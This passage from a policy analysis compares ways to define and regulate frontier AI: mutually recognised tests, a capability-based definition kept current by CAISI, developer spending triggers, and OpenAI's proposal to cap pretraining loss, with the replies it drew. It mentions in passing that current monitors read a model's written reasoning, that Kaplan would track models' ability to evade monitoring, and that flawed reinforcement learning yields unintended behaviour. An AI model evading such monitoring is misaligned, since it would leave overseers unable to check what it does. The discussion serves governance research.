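Faveri and colleagues also suggest that governments write international standards into their laws, and mention ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organization manages its work on AI. This standard could give companies common procedures, but not a way to identify which models are dangerous. Standards can also arrive late, which was one reason the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems.

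### Mutual recognition of tests

Under mutual recognition, one government accepts another's test results and applies its own law to them. For example, Britain could measure how often a model breaks into a simulated network, the AI Office could use the result to assess systemic risk, and American officials could use it to decide whether to grant an export license.

This would reduce duplication without forcing governments to agree on how much risk to accept, but they would have to agree on the details of the test. A British result at 10 million tokens per attempt could seriously understate what the same model can do at 100 million. The joint tests of Llama 3.1 showed that small differences in method can change a score.

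Governments would also need to say which version they tested and whether its safeguards were on. For hacking and weapons tests, they would have to share sensitive questions and results. The June 2026 order on Mythos and Fable showed that the US government can cut off foreign testers without warning, so other governments would be unwise to give up their own ability to test.

Hiring tools might be an easier place to start. Tests of these tools involve no military secrets, and a second regulator could repeat one cheaply if it doubted the result.

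### A definition kept current by CAISI

Maldonado proposes that Congress direct CAISI, the federal testing center, to define frontier models by dangerous capabilities instead of training compute. CAISI would consult companies and update the definition regularly. The definition would cover a small, efficient model that could help with a serious cyberattack, and exempt a large but mediocre model.

Developers would no longer know in advance which duties apply to them, as they do under a compute threshold. Lawmakers could keep a compute threshold to decide which models to test, then base each model's duties on its test results.

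Maldonado also wants the category to stay small, which conflicts with defining it by danger. If 200 models could help someone kill thousands of people, a definition based on that ability should cover all of them, but one limited to the few most advanced models would leave most of them out. Congress would have to choose between these aims before CAISI could write a useful definition.

CAISI would also need more power, because it currently tests models only from developers that agree. Concerns about its independence from the White House would matter more if its definition decided who had legal duties. Other governments couldn't adopt the definition if its tests were classified, like the one President Trump ordered in June.

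### Rules triggered by the developer

Lawmakers could also regulate companies instead of individual models. California's revenue test and the spending test in Michigan's bill already do this in part.

A rule based entirely on the developer would apply to any company that spent, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and computing. It would cover all the company's models, including efficient ones and those used only internally. Nobody would need to know how many operations went into training Fable. Auditors already check companies' accounts, so officials in different countries could verify spending more easily than training compute.

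Spending would be a better test than revenue. A revenue test would cover a large supermarket chain that trained a small model to forecast sales, but miss a well-funded laboratory with no customers. A spending test would still miss a startup that cheaply distilled a dangerous model from someone else's.

A developer-based trigger would suit duties that concern the whole company, such as writing a safety framework, protecting whistleblowers and securing its computers. It can't show which of the company's models need a weapons test. CSIS gives no evidence on how well such triggers work, and the laws that use them are too new to have produced much evidence.

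### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. Lower numbers are better for both.

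GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, according to *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.7 would mean about 50%. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7.

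He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. As Abu-Fadel notes, he doesn't set the limit or say who would check it.

A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on training compute because it would still apply to models that need less compute thanks to better algorithms. If a developer trains an equally good predictor with a tenth of the compute, its loss stays the same.

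Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, says that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

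OpenAI's own data support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming almost three years apart.

Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be dangerous. They think limiting perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development.

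Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one company divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, the first model's loss is 0.8 per token, while the second's is 0.625 and appears to have passed the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing by characters instead would give both models a loss of 0.2 per character. The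 companies would still have to test on the same text and make sure neither model had seen it in training.

Even a well-enforced limit would not stop progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, at a fixed loss, open-weight reasoning models still improve about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

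Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports figures on AI's share of the company's research, the oversight of its agents, and its use of computing power. It also promises access for outside evaluators.

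Outsiders may still be unable to publish everything they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. That is a reasonable concern, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down, or a government deciding whether to accept the result, would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.
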